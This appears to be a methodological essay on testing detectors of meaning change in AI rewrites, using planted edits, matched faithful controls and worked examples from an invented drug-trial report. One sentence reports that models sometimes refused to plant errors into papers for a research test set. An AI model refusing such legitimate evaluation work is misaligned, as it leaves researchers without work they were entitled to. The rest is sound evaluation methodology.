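# Testing detectors of meaning change with planted edits

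## What planted changes measure and why detectors need them

A detector of meaning change compares a document with a rewritten version and reports whether the two mean the same thing. People need such detectors because they now use AI systems for much of their rewriting, and these systems can change a text's meaning while improving its wording. Suppose a staff handbook says, "Employees may work from abroad for up to 30 days a year, provided that the payroll office has approved the country in advance. During this time it remains necessary for them to attend the weekly team meeting." A manager asks an assistant to tidy the passage, and it returns, "Employees may work from abroad for up to 30 days a year. They must still attend the weekly team meeting." The second sentence is shorter but means the same as before. The first has lost the condition about payroll approval, so the handbook now allows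 employees to work from countries that the payroll office hasn't approved.

Nothing in the new version looks wrong on its own. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) point out in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* that people who delegate editing may lack the time or expertise to review the result. The errors in the paper's long simulated editing jobs were sparse, severe and easy to overlook. An organisation with thousands of rewrites will therefore want an automatic check, and it can choose from three families of detector.

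A text diff lists the words that differ between two versions, and a similarity score reduces the comparison to a single number. A diff marks the harmless and harmful edits in the handbook the same way.

An entailment model is a classifier that takes two passages and estimates whether the second must be true if the first is. The original handbook passage does not entail the rewrite, because an employee in an unapproved country has permission only under the rewrite.

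A model judge is a language model instructed to compare the two texts and give a verdict or a score. It can in principle respond to any difference a human reader would notice, but its answers may also vary with the wording of the instruction.

### Why a count of flags is hard to read

Until somebody has tested a detector, the share of rewrites it flags is compatible with almost any true rate of meaning change. Suppose the organisation runs one of these detectors over 1,000 rewrites and it flags 50, or 5%. Perhaps 500 rewrites changed the meaning and the detector caught one in ten of them. Or perhaps none did, and all 50 flagged rewrites were harmless paraphrases. Comparing two assistants does not solve the problem, since the one with fewer flags may make the kind of change that the detector misses.

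There is some reason to think this worry matters in practice. Laban and colleagues wrote a separate scoring program for each of 52 document types because they believed general-purpose similarity measures miss subtle changes in meaning. When they compared such measures with their own scores, even a model judge built on GPT 5.4 explained at most 25% of the variance in those scores. Because the comparison treats their own scores as the standard, it is evidence that the measures disagree, but it does not directly give any detector's error rate.

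### The basic rates

A rewrite changes the meaning of its original when it would lead a careful reader to understand differently what the text claims, requires or permits, or how certain or favourable the writer is. This includes framing shifts, which change the evaluation, emphasis or implied attitude but leave the stated facts the same. Differences of wording alone do not count. In an example from Laban and colleagues, replacing 200 g of butter in a recipe with 0.2 kg changes only the wording, but replacing it with 800 g changes the meaning. A faithful rewrite alters wording but, as far as checking can show, not meaning.

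To test a detector, a tester can take 100 faithful rewrites and make a second copy of each, with one known alteration put in on purpose. The altered copies carry the planted changes. The untouched copies are the controls, and each control forms a matched pair with its altered copy. The tester then runs the detector on all 200 texts, each alongside its original. If the detector returns a score instead of a yes or no, the tester also has to fix a threshold, the score at which the output counts as a flag. The results, with invented numbers, fill four cells:

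| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrites with a planted change | 80 (caught) | 20 (missed) | 100 |
| Controls | 5 (false alarms) | 95 (correctly passed) | 100 |

Recall is the share of changed rewrites that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of controls that it flags, here 5 of 100, or 5%. Each rate comes from a single row of the table, so neither depends on how many texts of each kind the tester prepared.

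Precision is the share of flagged rewrites that really contain a change of meaning. It can mislead because it is calculated from a column, which mixes the two rows, so it depends on how many texts are in each row. In the test it is 80 of 85, or 94%, but only because the tester chose to alter half the texts. In real use it depends on prevalence, the share of real rewrites that contain a change of meaning. If prevalence is 4%, then 1,000 real rewrites include 40 changed ones, of which this detector catches 32, and 960 unchanged ones, of which it flags 48. It is right about 32 of its 80 flags, a precision of 40%. Most people would call this detector fairly good, yet it flags 8% of the rewrites, twice the true prevalence.

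Planted changes measure recall and the false-alarm rate directly. They cannot measure prevalence, because the tester decides what proportion of cases contain a change. But an analyst can use both rates in a correction formula to estimate prevalence from a raw count of flags.

### Known answers and labelled answers

The obvious alternative is to collect real rewrites and ask people to label the ones that changed the meaning. Its great advantage is that the changes are ones assistants actually make, but the labelling takes a lot of work. At a prevalence of 4%, annotators who missed nothing would have to compare 2,500 pairs of texts to find 100 changed ones. Annotators' recall is unknown, though, and a tired reader could easily miss a change like the dropped proviso in the handbook.

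Human annotators also disagree with one another. Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021) studied automatic scores for computer-generated text in *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*. They describe human judgement as reliable but slow and expensive. They used six collections of human ratings, three of which had published figures for agreement between annotators. These figures ranged from 0.63 to 0.71, where 1 is complete agreement, and researchers in that field regard such values as good. The ratings concerned qualities such as fluency and coverage, so the figures are only a rough guide to how well people would agree about changes of meaning.

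The tester chooses an edit, plants it in a rewrite, and records its place and type before any detector runs, so every detector can be checked against the same known answer. That answer is trustworthy only if the rewrite is otherwise faithful and the planted edit changes the meaning. People still need to check both, but checking a single marked edit is much less work than searching a whole document for an unknown change.

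Reversible tasks also provide known answers. Laban and colleagues asked models to make an edit and then undo it, for example by splitting an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense and then merging the files. A perfect model would return the original ledger, so any difference in content is an error. This works well for measuring the models, but it is less useful for a request to tidy a paragraph, because tidying has no inverse. Nobody can recover the manager's exact original phrasing from the tidied version, and failing to recover it would not be an error.

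### Error seeding in software

Software engineers worked out the logic of planting around 1970, with a team of people testing a program as the detector. Harlan D. Mills of IBM set it out in a technical report, *On the Statistical Validation of Computer Programs*. Later writers usually date the report to 1972, but *Publications of H.D. Mills* (2017), a catalogue of his papers, gives July 1970. Gerald Weinberg described a similar scheme in *The Psychology of Computer Programming* (1971). He took it from radar surveillance, where artificial aircraft on the screen kept the operators alert and provided a running measure of their performance.

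In Mills's scheme, an engineer inserts known faults into a program at random, and testers then look for faults as usual. Richards (1974), in *Computer Software*, a report for the US Navy, says that the seeded faults are used to "calibrate the testing process" and to estimate the number of native faults, which programmers made by accident. Cameron (2013), in *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, refers to recall, the share of seeded faults found so far, as the "seed-discovery effectiveness" of the testing.

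Suppose an engineer seeds 20 faults, and the testers find 15 of them along with 30 native ones. They have found 75% of the seeded faults. If they have also found 75% of the native faults, then 30 is three quarters of the total. A guide to software testing from the US National Bureau of Standards gives the calculation as a formula:

native faults ≈ native faults found × faults seeded ÷ seeded faults found = 30 × 20 ÷ 15 = 40

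About 10 native faults are still in the program. This estimate is coarse because the numbers are so small. If the testers had found 14 of the seeded faults instead of 15, the estimated total of native faults would have been about 43, and if they had found 16, it would have been about 38.

The formula assumes that seeded and native faults are equally easy to find. If the testers find 75% of the seeded faults but only half of the native ones, and they have found 30 native faults, there are 60 native faults in total, but the formula still gives 40. Richards considered the assumption hard to satisfy because an engineer who wants to imitate the native faults does not know what they are like. The textbook chapter *Fault-Based Testing* (2007) compares seeded faults to tagged chub and native faults to trout. Biologists can tag 1,000 chub, release them into a lake, and estimate the number of untagged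 chub from the proportion of tagged ones in later catches. They cannot use the same tags to count the trout unless trout and chub are equally easy to catch or the biologists know how the two differ.

*Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report from the Polytechnic Institute of New York, found little hard data on how much planted and real errors differ in real programs, only a general impression that some errors are found at once while others are hard for anyone to find. One remedy it proposed was to sort errors by difficulty and make a separate estimate for each category. Testers of a meaning-change detector can similarly measure recall separately for dropped conditions, altered numbers, shifts of framing and so on, because a single average will mostly reflect whichever kinds they happened to plant. They must still assume that, within each category, planted changes are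 about as hard to spot as real ones.

Error seeding also had no real counterpart to controls, because a programmer checks each reported fault against the code and false alarms drop out before the calculation. Nobody will check every flag that a detector raises over thousands of rewrites, so the false alarms stay in the count, and whoever tests the detector has to measure their rate separately with controls.

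A later method, mutation analysis, came closer to the matched pair. Its developers, DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, made many copies of a program, put one small fault in each, and checked whether a set of tests could tell each faulty copy, or mutant, from the original. Some mutants, however, behave exactly like the original program. In an example in *Fault-Based Testing*, a set of tests detects one of four mutants, a score of 25%. One of the other three turns out to be equivalent to the original, so it is excluded and the score rises to one in three. A planted edit that does not change the meaning lowers a detector's measured recall in the same way, because the detector is right to pass it but is scored as having missed a change.

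### From programs to texts

Researchers in text evaluation developed a similar method for testing metrics, the automatic scores that rate machine translations and summaries. They had usually validated a metric by showing that its scores correlated with human ratings of overall quality. Sai and colleagues objected that such a correlation reveals little about which faults affect a metric's scores. They took sound outputs and damaged them in one respect at a time. For instance, they changed "Cameron is the director of Titanic" to "Kate is the director of Titanic", which is just as fluent but false. A metric that measures factual correctness should give the second sentence a lower score.

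Sai and colleagues wrote 34 templates for planted edits and used them to test 25 metrics across six tasks, including translation and summarisation. As controls, some templates made harmless edits that should barely change a score, such as replacing "delicious" with "tasty". They also asked people how far each edit should move the score, and the metrics disagreed with the human answers for several kinds of edit. A metric can evidently track overall quality to some degree and still miss a particular fault. However, these metrics rated general quality, and a detector of meaning change has a narrower job, so it may not share their failures.

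### Two senses of calibration

By calibrating a testing process, Richards meant trying it on cases with known answers and recording how far off its results are, as an engineer does with a thermometer. A detector is calibrated in this sense once its recall and false-alarm rate are known for a stated kind of text and a stated threshold. A calibrated detector may still be poor, with a recall of only 40%, for example, but its users can allow for its known error rates.

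In statistics and machine learning, "calibrated" has a second meaning, which concerns probabilities. A model judge that returns a probability of changed meaning is calibrated in this sense if, among all the rewrites to which it gives 80%, about 80% did change. Neither property guarantees the other. If 4% of rewrites changed the meaning, a judge that answers "4%" for every rewrite gives perfectly calibrated probabilities but cannot tell a changed rewrite from a faithful one. Another judge might give every changed rewrite 30% and every faithful one 20%, which are the wrong probabilities, but it would make no errors with a threshold of 25%.

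Calibrated probabilities also depend on how common changes are. If a detector's scores are calibrated on a test set where half the texts have a planted change, they will be much too high for real documents of which 4% have changed, even if the detector's recall and false-alarm rate are the same in both.

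## Preparing faithful rewrites as controls

Testers can count false alarms only on faithful rewrites, since a flag on a rewrite that changes the meaning is correct. The rewrites must also differ in wording from the original, because differences in wording cause the false alarms. A text diff run on unedited copies marks nothing, so its false-alarm rate appears to be 0%. On the handbook's tidied sentence about the weekly team meeting, the same diff marks most of the words even though the meaning is the same. An organisation will run its detector only on rewrites, so it would get far more false alarms than a test on copies suggested.

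In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of comparison matters. They studied language models answering medical questions, but the logic also applies to detectors. Researchers commonly change one fact in a question, such as the patient's gender, and attribute any change in the answer to that fact. Swapping the gender in 919 case descriptions changed 14.9% of DeepSeek-R1's answers, but paraphrasing one sentence instead changed 14.1%. In another experiment, they tested 24 combinations of edit, question and model. In 14, the edit changed the answers by more than the model's ordinary variation on an unedited question, but 12 of those effects were no longer significant when compared with a paraphrase that altered about as many words.

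### The running example

The examples from here on use an invented news item about a medical trial:

> The trial enrolled 412 patients aged 65 or over with high blood pressure. Every morning, half of them took a new drug and the other half took a placebo. After six months, average blood pressure had fallen further in the group taking the drug. According to the lead investigator, the drug may also lower the risk of stroke.

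This is a faithful rewrite of it:

> The trial had 412 participants, all at least 65 years old and with high blood pressure. Each morning, half took a placebo and half took a new drug. Six months later, average blood pressure had dropped more among those on the drug. The lead investigator said that the drug may also reduce the risk of stroke.

The rewrite changes almost every phrase but keeps the sample size (412), the age limit (65 or over), the hedge ("may") and the attribution to the lead investigator.

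### A ladder of controls

Controls can differ from their originals a little or a lot. If a tester groups them by how much they differ and reports a false-alarm rate for each group, users can see what triggers the detector.

| Rung | Example | What a flag shows |
|---|---|---|
| Identical copy | No edit | The detector's output is noisy, or its scale has no fixed point for "same" |
| Punctuation and spelling | "Every morning, half of them" → "Every morning half of them" | It reacts to characters that make no difference to the meaning |
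| Synonyms and syntax | "may also lower the risk" → "may also reduce the risk" | It reacts to the choice of words or the grammatical form |
| Reordering | "a new drug ... a placebo" → "a placebo ... a new drug" | It depends on where in the text a statement stands |
| Heavy paraphrase | The whole rewrite above | It cannot recognise the same claims once most of the wording has gone |

Even small edits need checking. "Patients who had high blood pressure took the drug" implies that other patients did not take it, but adding commas around "who had high blood pressure" makes the sentence mean that all the patients had high blood pressure and took the drug. Changes to spelling and layout are usually safer than changes to words. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, catalogued 68 edits, most of them meant to preserve meaning, and had a language model compare texts before and after. The model rated the meaning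 as the same every time for changes to layout and to conventions such as date formats and quotation marks, and 74% of the time for edits to individual words, including typos, synonyms and dropped small words.

Some detectors have trouble with particular changes of syntax. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, had GPT-4o rewrite summaries in seven ways meant to keep them factually accurate, then ran six metrics that score whether a source document supports a summary. The rewriting changed the scores of all six metrics to some degree. UniEval mishandled logically equivalent negations in all three collections. In the trial report, such a negation would replace "aged 65 or over" with "none of them under 65". Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, had already found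 UniEval and another metric, MiniCheck, highly sensitive to negations of this kind. An average over all types of rewrite could easily hide such a weakness.

For synonyms and reordering, testers can borrow sentence pairs that people have already judged. *TRUE* (2022) describes one such collection, PAWS, which has 108,463 sentence pairs that share many words. The pairs came from swapping words and from translating sentences into another language and back, and human raters judged which pairs were paraphrases.

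Collections made for testing factual accuracy need more care, because a summary can leave out half of its source and still be accurate. Of the seven rewrites used by Mujahid and colleagues, one compressed the summary further and another inserted an unrelated sentence from the source. Neither would be a suitable control here, since a detector of meaning change should flag missing and added claims.

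Heavy paraphrases are the hardest controls to prepare, but they matter most if people ask their assistant to rewrite whole documents. Kwon (2026) shows how controls can expose a bad detection rule in *FACTWASH*, a study of AI systems that rewrite conversations as stored notes. Kwon tested a rule that flags any note that keeps a noun but drops its modifier. The rule would catch a note that changes "Alice can access the test server" to "Alice has server access", which widens her permission, but it also flagged 86 of 89 notes that should have passed.

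The amount of rewording also matters when testers compare controls with planted changes. Yang and colleagues found that on one medical question, paraphrasing 5% of the words changed about 6% of a model's answers, while paraphrasing 60% changed about 14%. If a tester planted changes in nearly untouched copies and used heavy paraphrases as controls, the difference in rewording could hide the effect of the planted changes. Matched pairs avoid this because both texts contain the same rewording.

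### The identical-document test

An identical copy checks the instrument itself, like reading a set of scales with nothing on them. Measures of overlap always pass this check. Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues (2025) point out in *JUDGEBERT* that BERTScore, which compares texts using numerical representations of their words, gives identical texts a perfect score because of how its algorithm works.

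An entailment model can do worse on this test and still be useful. In *LexFlip*, Baral (2026) paired French legal sentences with themselves, and an entailment model gave the pairs an average score of only 0.78 out of 1, with 1.3% reaching 0.99. Yet this model reacted much more strongly than the overlap measures to edits that reversed a sentence's legal force. Baral advises readers to report the identical-pair score "but do not filter on it". A score of 0.78 need not cause false alarms if the threshold is well below it.

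Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues ran the test on a model judge in the October 2026 version of *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*. They used Gemma 4, a Google model with openly available weights, and gave it four prompts. For each prompt, they compared each of about 2,000 documents, from 1 to 19 sentences long, with itself.

Three of the prompts asked for a score from 0 to 100. The first defined similarity of meaning and described four bands of scores, the second gave only the definition, and the third used a six-level scale adapted from a standard benchmark. With each of these prompts, identical documents scored 100 more than 99% of the time.

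The remaining prompt had the model read one document at a time and list its facts as triples, each with a subject, a relation and an object. To compare two documents, a program divided the number of triples common to both lists by the number of distinct triples in either, and multiplied by 100. Identical documents should have scored 100, but they averaged 58, and more than a third scored below 50.

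The model often extracted different triples from the same text, which lowered the scores of identical pairs. One pair, in which both texts were the sentence "The half-built sloop was formally christened Stork on 25 May 1756", scored 33. The subject of the triple containing the date was "the half-built sloop" in one extraction and "Stork" in the other. The program required exact matches, so it counted them as different facts. (If each extraction produced two triples and only one matched, the lists shared one of three distinct triples, which gives 33.) Longer documents offered more chances of a mismatch. The shortest, with no more than three sentences, averaged 71, while those with at least 14 averaged 53.

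This noise hid the planted changes. Pairs with a planted change in one sentence averaged between 47 and 51, depending on the type of change. An altered pair outscored an identical pair of the same length 37% to 41% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the changes had no effect. No threshold can turn scores like these into a useful detector, because one that passes most identical documents will also pass most altered ones.

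The near-perfect results of the other three prompts do not rule out that the model would flag a paraphrase, because it sees both documents and may simply recognise that the text repeats. The results also do not show that its scores are stable on texts that differ. When Aksoy and colleagues twice scored the same single sentences against altered versions, their seven judges gave exactly the same score both times for only 19% to 70% of the pairs.

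### Certifying a rewrite as faithful

Someone has to confirm that every control other than the identical copy keeps the original's meaning. The most reliable way is probably to compare the two texts claim by claim. A reader splits the original into separate claims, looks for each one in the rewrite, and then checks the rewrite for anything added.

The first sentence of the trial report contains three claims: there were 412 patients, all were 65 or over, and all had high blood pressure. Suppose a candidate rewrite begins, "The trial enrolled 412 patients over 65 with high blood pressure." This excludes anyone who was exactly 65. A person reading for the general sense would probably miss the change, because the rewrite sounds like a tidier version of the original. Someone checking the age limit separately is more likely to notice. Readers should also check that the rewrite sounds as certain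 and as favourable as the original, since a list of claims may not capture that.

In *RARR*, Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022) asked annotators whether a revision preserved the intent of the original completely, somewhat or not at all, and counted only "completely" as preserved. The same rule suits controls. Readers also need an "ambiguous" label so that they don't have to guess. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), which re-examined test sets for fact-checking models, describes several sources of ambiguity, two of which could easily arise in the trial report. One is a rewrite that relies on outside knowledge, such as "hypertension" for "high blood pressure". The other is rounding, since whether "about 400 patients" means the same as "412 patients" depends on what the reader needs the number for.

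At least two people should label each candidate independently, without knowing how any detector has scored it. Kwon labelled blind, seeing only the source and the stored note, with notes the tool had flagged mixed in with those it had passed, and reported the ambiguous cases separately. But Kwon was the only labeller, and after relabelling 40 items in a fresh order, had given the same label to just 28. Kwon was also stricter the second time, flagging six items that had passed the first time and passing only two that had been flagged.

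Raw agreement can be misleading when nearly every candidate is faithful. Suppose two readers each label 90% of the rewrites faithful and the rest changed. If they assigned the labels at random, they would still agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the readers agree on 88%, kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kwon's 70% agreement across four labels gave a kappa of 0.47.

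Low agreement sometimes means that readers are applying different standards. Baral reanalysed the ratings of five law students who had scored 297 simplified insurance clauses from 1 to 10 for how well they kept the legal meaning. Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but handles more than two raters, was 0.104 when any two different scores counted as full disagreement and 0.325 when close scores counted as partial agreement. Three of the students averaged 7.61 and the other two averaged 4.34. Averaging all five students' scores would have given a middling number that reflected neither standard. It is better to settle the standard on practice items first and then accept only rewrites that every reader calls faithful.

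Agreement doesn't prove that the readers are right, because they may all miss the same change. A tester can measure how often this happens by including some rewrites with planted changes. If each reader catches 80% of them and their misses are independent, two readers will both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. In practice the figure will be higher, because readers all tend to miss the same subtle changes, such as "over 65".

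A language model can do some of the sorting first, but people should make the final decision. Tran sensibly used a different model as the judge from the one that wrote the paraphrases, and also measured how many characters had changed, so that near-copies would not inflate the results. The judge labelled only 15% of the edits meant to change the content as "same meaning", compared with 67% of those meant to preserve it. However, it also passed a pair in which the original question began "What is the capital of France" and the rewrite began "Why did the capital of France", which are almost certainly different questions.

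### Bad controls and easy controls

Some changed rewrites will get past the readers anyway. When a detector correctly flags one of them, the tester records a false alarm. If a share *c* of the controls contains an unnoticed change, and the detector catches such changes at its usual recall, then:

measured false-alarm rate = true rate + *c* × (recall − true rate)

If 10 of 100 controls have actually changed in meaning, a detector with 80% recall and a true false-alarm rate of 5% flags about 8 of those 10 and 4.5 of the other 90, for a measured false-alarm rate of 12.5%. A detector with 40% recall and the same true rate would have a measured rate of only 8.5%. Bad controls therefore penalise the better detector. In matched pairs they can also inflate recall, because the altered copy has two changes and flagging either counts as a detection.

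Contamination on this scale is plausible. *Verifying the Verifiers* checked 1,749 labelled items and found that 6.7% had the wrong label and another 9.1% were ambiguous. These errors were enough to change the ranking of the models. The items came from fact-checking rather than rewriting, but the labelling task is similar.

Strict filtering reduces this error but introduces the opposite one. Readers are more likely to doubt a heavy paraphrase than a corrected comma, so the controls that remain tend to be easy. Suppose a detector flags 2% of 60 lightly edited rewrites and 15% of 40 heavy paraphrases, all of them faithful. Its overall false-alarm rate is 7.2%. If readers discard 30 of the paraphrases as doubtful, the rate on the remaining 70 controls falls to about 3.9%.

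Automatic filters can have the same effect. The procedure in *What Makes a Good Paraphrase* (2023) uses scores such as word overlap to remove candidates too close to the original or too far from it, and a linguist sees only the rest. This saves work but may discard good heavy paraphrases.

Testers can reduce this problem by reporting, for each rung, both the false-alarm rate and the number of candidates they discarded. They can also run the detector on the ambiguous rewrites and report the result separately. If it flags far more of them than of the certified controls, the rate measured on the certified controls probably understates the false-alarm rate in everyday use. Each rung needs enough controls, because a rate based on a dozen texts will have a wide confidence interval, the range in which the true rate plausibly lies.

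### Keeping the detector out of the selection

A tester should not use the detector under test to choose the controls. If the tester keeps only the rewrites that an entailment model accepts, that model will have a false-alarm rate of 0% on them, whatever its real rate is. A related detector's false-alarm rate may also come out too low. Mujahid and colleagues checked their rewrites with an entailment model, and two of the six metrics they tested were built on entailment models. They acknowledge that without human annotation they can't be certain that every rewrite was accurate.

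Similar problems arise when one model both writes the controls and judges them. In *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026) used language models to write paraphrases and increasingly damaged versions of texts for testing evaluation metrics. They regard circularity as critical mainly when the same model generates and judges the texts. A model that treats "65 or over" and "over 65" as equivalent may replace the first with the second in a control and then fail to flag the change.

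A less obvious form of selection happens after the test. A tester looks through the flagged controls, finds that a few did change the meaning, and removes them. Each removal is justified, but because nobody rechecks the unflagged controls, the correction can only lower the false-alarm rate. A fairer check is to send both flagged and unflagged controls back to the readers without saying which were flagged.

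Controls should also come from the same source as the rewrites with planted changes. *SummExecEdit* (2024), a test set for factual accuracy in summaries, contains 2,121 inaccurate summaries produced by GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, and 2,120 accurate ones from an older set, SummEdits. ChatGPT wrote the edited summaries in SummEdits, according to *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (2023), which introduced that set. A detector could therefore tell some of the accurate summaries from the inaccurate ones by style alone. Matched pairs prevent this because both texts have the same style.

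## Choosing the changes and planting them

If a detector catches every altered number but misses every removed hedge, its recall is 90% on a test set with nine altered numbers for every removed hedge, and 10% on a set with the opposite ratio. It therefore helps to choose the types of change first and to plant enough of each to measure recall by type.

### A catalogue of changes

The table lists eleven changes to the faithful rewrite of the trial report. Each goes into its own copy of the rewrite.

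| Type | Edit to the rewrite | Effect | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | "had dropped more" → "had not dropped more" | Reverses the main finding | Doctors reject a drug that worked |
| Altered number | "412 participants" → "4,120 participants" | Strengthens the evidence | Readers trust the result too much |
| Altered unit | "Six months later" → "Six weeks later" | Strengthens the claim by making the drug seem faster | Patients give up on the drug too soon |
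| Swapped entity | "those on the drug" → "those on the placebo" | Reverses the main finding | Readers think the drug did worse than a dummy pill |
| "And" and "or" exchanged | "65 years old and with high blood pressure" → "65 years old or with high blood pressure" | Weakens the description of the participants | Doctors apply the result to people unlike those in the trial |
| Dropped clause | "half took a placebo and half took a new drug" → "half took a new drug" | Removes a claim | Readers think there was no placebo and dismiss a sound result |
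| Dropped qualifier | "average blood pressure" → "blood pressure" | Strengthens the finding | Patients expect the drug to work for everyone |
| Added qualifier | "those on the drug" → "the men on the drug" | Weakens the finding by narrowing it | Women miss out on a useful drug |
| Removed hedge | "may also reduce" → "also reduces" | Strengthens a claim | People take the drug to prevent strokes without good evidence |
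| Removed attribution | "The lead investigator said that the drug may" → "The drug may" | Removes the claim about who said it | One person's opinion passes for a finding of the trial |
| Altered time scope | "Each morning" → "Each morning for the first month" | Adds a limit | Patients stop treatment after a month |

Two edits of the same type can have opposite effects. Changing 412 to 4,120 makes the evidence look stronger, while changing it to 41 would make it look weaker. Deleting words can also do more than remove a claim. In the staff handbook, deleting the condition widened a permission. One of Sai and colleagues' templates drops small words and turns "I was being followed" into "I followed", which reverses who followed whom. Testers should record each edit's effect separately from its type, because a detector may be good at catching added claims but poor at catching lost ones.

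### Planting by rule

The simplest automatic method is to write rules that find a pattern in a sentence and edit it. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, used such rules to train FactCC, a model that checks whether a summary agrees with its source. They had found that most mistakes made by the summarisation systems of the time involved wrong names, numbers or pronouns.

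Their program took single sentences from news articles and altered them in four ways. It swapped a name for another name from the article, swapped a number or date for another number or date, swapped a pronoun for a different one of the same grammatical kind, or added or removed "not" after an auxiliary verb. To make examples that kept the meaning, it translated sentences into another language and back. The program produced 1,003,355 examples, about half of them altered, and recorded where each edit was.

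Some of the edits were so absurd that a reader could spot them without seeing the original. The program kept people, places and institutions in one pool of names, so "Charlton coach Guy Luzon" became "Charlton coach Bordeaux". A pronoun swap turned "his estranged wife Mona Dotcom" into "your estranged wife Mona Dotcom". Later rules were stricter about replacing a word with one of the same kind. *GO FIGURE* (2020) swapped names only within the same category, and distinguished names that appear elsewhere in the source from names that do not appear in it. *Analyzing and Evaluating Faithfulness in Dialogue Summarization* (2022) handled dates separately from other numbers and added swaps between the speakers in a conversation.

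*Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (2021) describes edits like FactCC's as "entity-centric", because they mostly affect names and noun phrases. It also notes that rules have the advantage of letting the program mark the exact words where it introduced the error. But conditions, hedges and attributions take so many forms that a simple pattern will miss most of them. Kryściński and colleagues found that most of FactCC's mistakes involved common-sense errors, which people could spot easily but which were hard to write rules for.

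The 34 templates of Sai and colleagues cover a wider range, including dropped phrases, added text and altered attributes. They were meant to test metrics of general quality, so many do not suit a detector of meaning change. Jumbling "We play badminton every evening" into "We badminton every evening play" damages the grammar but leaves the meaning clear. Another template makes two changes at once, turning "A small boy playing with a red ball" into "A tall boy playing with a green ball".

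Even a careful rule can change a different claim from the one the tester had in mind. Anschütz, Miguel Lozano and Groh (2023), in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, wrote a program that analyses a sentence's grammar and then applies one of five rules. Two remove a negation, as when "I didn't know what to do" becomes "I knew what to do", and the other three add one to the main verb or its auxiliary. The main verb in the last sentence of the trial rewrite is "said", so the program would produce "The lead investigator did not say that the drug may also reduce the risk of stroke." This is grammatical and changes the meaning, but it denies only that the investigator made the claim about strokes, not the claim itself.

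### Human writers and language models

People can plant every type in the catalogue and can usually tell whether the result makes sense. But they are slow, and they don't always plant the type the tester requested. In *BUMP*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2022) asked for errors of particular types, and 16% of the edits were of another type.

*CLIFF* (2021) used a method between rules and free writing, in which a program deletes a phrase and a language model fills the gap. In one example, the original sentence said that a rare owl "found emaciated in Flintshire is now recuperating well". When the program deleted only the place, the model filled in "a field in South Yorkshire", which is wrong but plausible. When the program also deleted "emaciated", the model wrote that the owl was found dead in London and is now recuperating well, which is contradictory.

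A tester can now give a language model a written specification of the edits instead, and published prompts suggest what to include. *PlainQAFact* (2025) defines each type of edit and gives an example, such as changing "59 million people" to "64 million people". At least one of its definitions would not suit a test of meaning change, because it covers replacing a verb with a near-synonym that changes the meaning only "slightly". The example replaces "killed" with "stamped out", which a reader might well accept as a paraphrase. *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators* (2025) has the model identify the subject, predicate, object and attributes of the main clause, then change only the subject and keep the rest similar.

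The specification for removing a hedge might read: "Find one statement that the text presents as possible or likely. Make it sound certain, changing as few words as you can. Leave everything else alone. Return the exact words you replaced and the new words. If there is no such statement, return nothing." Without the last instruction, a model may force a change into a text that has no suitable statement.

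The tester also has to decide who chooses the type of each edit. In *Evian* (2026), a language model picks the error that best suits the text in one call and writes the altered version in another. This should make the edits more natural, but it may also produce hundreds of altered numbers and hardly any removed hedges. To measure recall by type, it is better to assign the types in advance and move to another document when the model finds no suitable place.

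Having a program insert the edit is also safer than having the model return the whole text, since a model that reproduces a document may change something else. *CLFEC* (2026), which plants errors in Chinese professional writing, has the model list the original words, the erroneous words and the type of each error. The original words must be a continuous passage of the text, so a program can find and replace them.

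In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5 extract the main claims of 623 machine-learning papers and then plant an error to undermine each claim. Early attempts sometimes produced superficial or stylistic mistakes, so the researchers rewrote the prompt to require a conceptual flaw that fitted the surrounding text. The models also sometimes refused to write false science.

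Language models are unreliable at giving numerical positions in a text, so Xi and colleagues searched each paper for the original wording quoted in the model's output. If there was no exact match, they accepted the closest passage with a similarity above 0.9 out of 1. About 12% of the remaining Gemini errors and 21% of the GPT 5 errors failed this step. Accepting only exact matches would be safer for a test of meaning change. If a model misquotes "at least 65" as "over 65" and repeats the mistake in its replacement, an approximate match lets a second change into the text.

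### Grading the damage

A tester may also want to know how serious a change must be before a detector reacts. Eigler and colleagues prompted language models to damage texts at six levels of severity. The table shows their scale for answers to questions, with invented examples based on the third sentence of the trial rewrite.

| Level | Instruction | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, paraphrase | Change the wording, keep the meaning | "After half a year, those on the drug had seen a larger average fall in blood pressure." |
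| 1, surface noise | Keep it true, but simplify or make numbers more general | "After several months, average blood pressure had dropped more among those on the drug." |
| 2, omission | Remove a specific detail | "Average blood pressure had dropped more among those on the drug." |
| 3, minor error | Replace a detail with a plausible wrong one | "Eight months later, average blood pressure had dropped more among those on the drug." |
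| 4, major error | Change the main subject or object | "Six months later, average blood pressure had dropped more among those on the placebo." |
| 5, fabrication | Write a fluent answer that is completely wrong | "The trial ended after a week, before anyone had measured blood pressure." |

Eigler and colleagues used the scale to rank 28 versions of seven metrics by how closely their scores followed the level of damage. They then compared this ranking with one based on human ratings of real outputs, using a correlation where 1 means the same order. For questions in Czech and Slovak about local topics, the correlation was above 0.9 in several set-ups. For news summaries, it was 0.83 when Qwen 3 30B wrote the damaged texts and 0.04 when Llama 3.3 70B did, although both had worked examples to follow. Each text is labelled with the level of damage the researchers requested, so the label can be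 wrong if the model doesn't follow the instructions.

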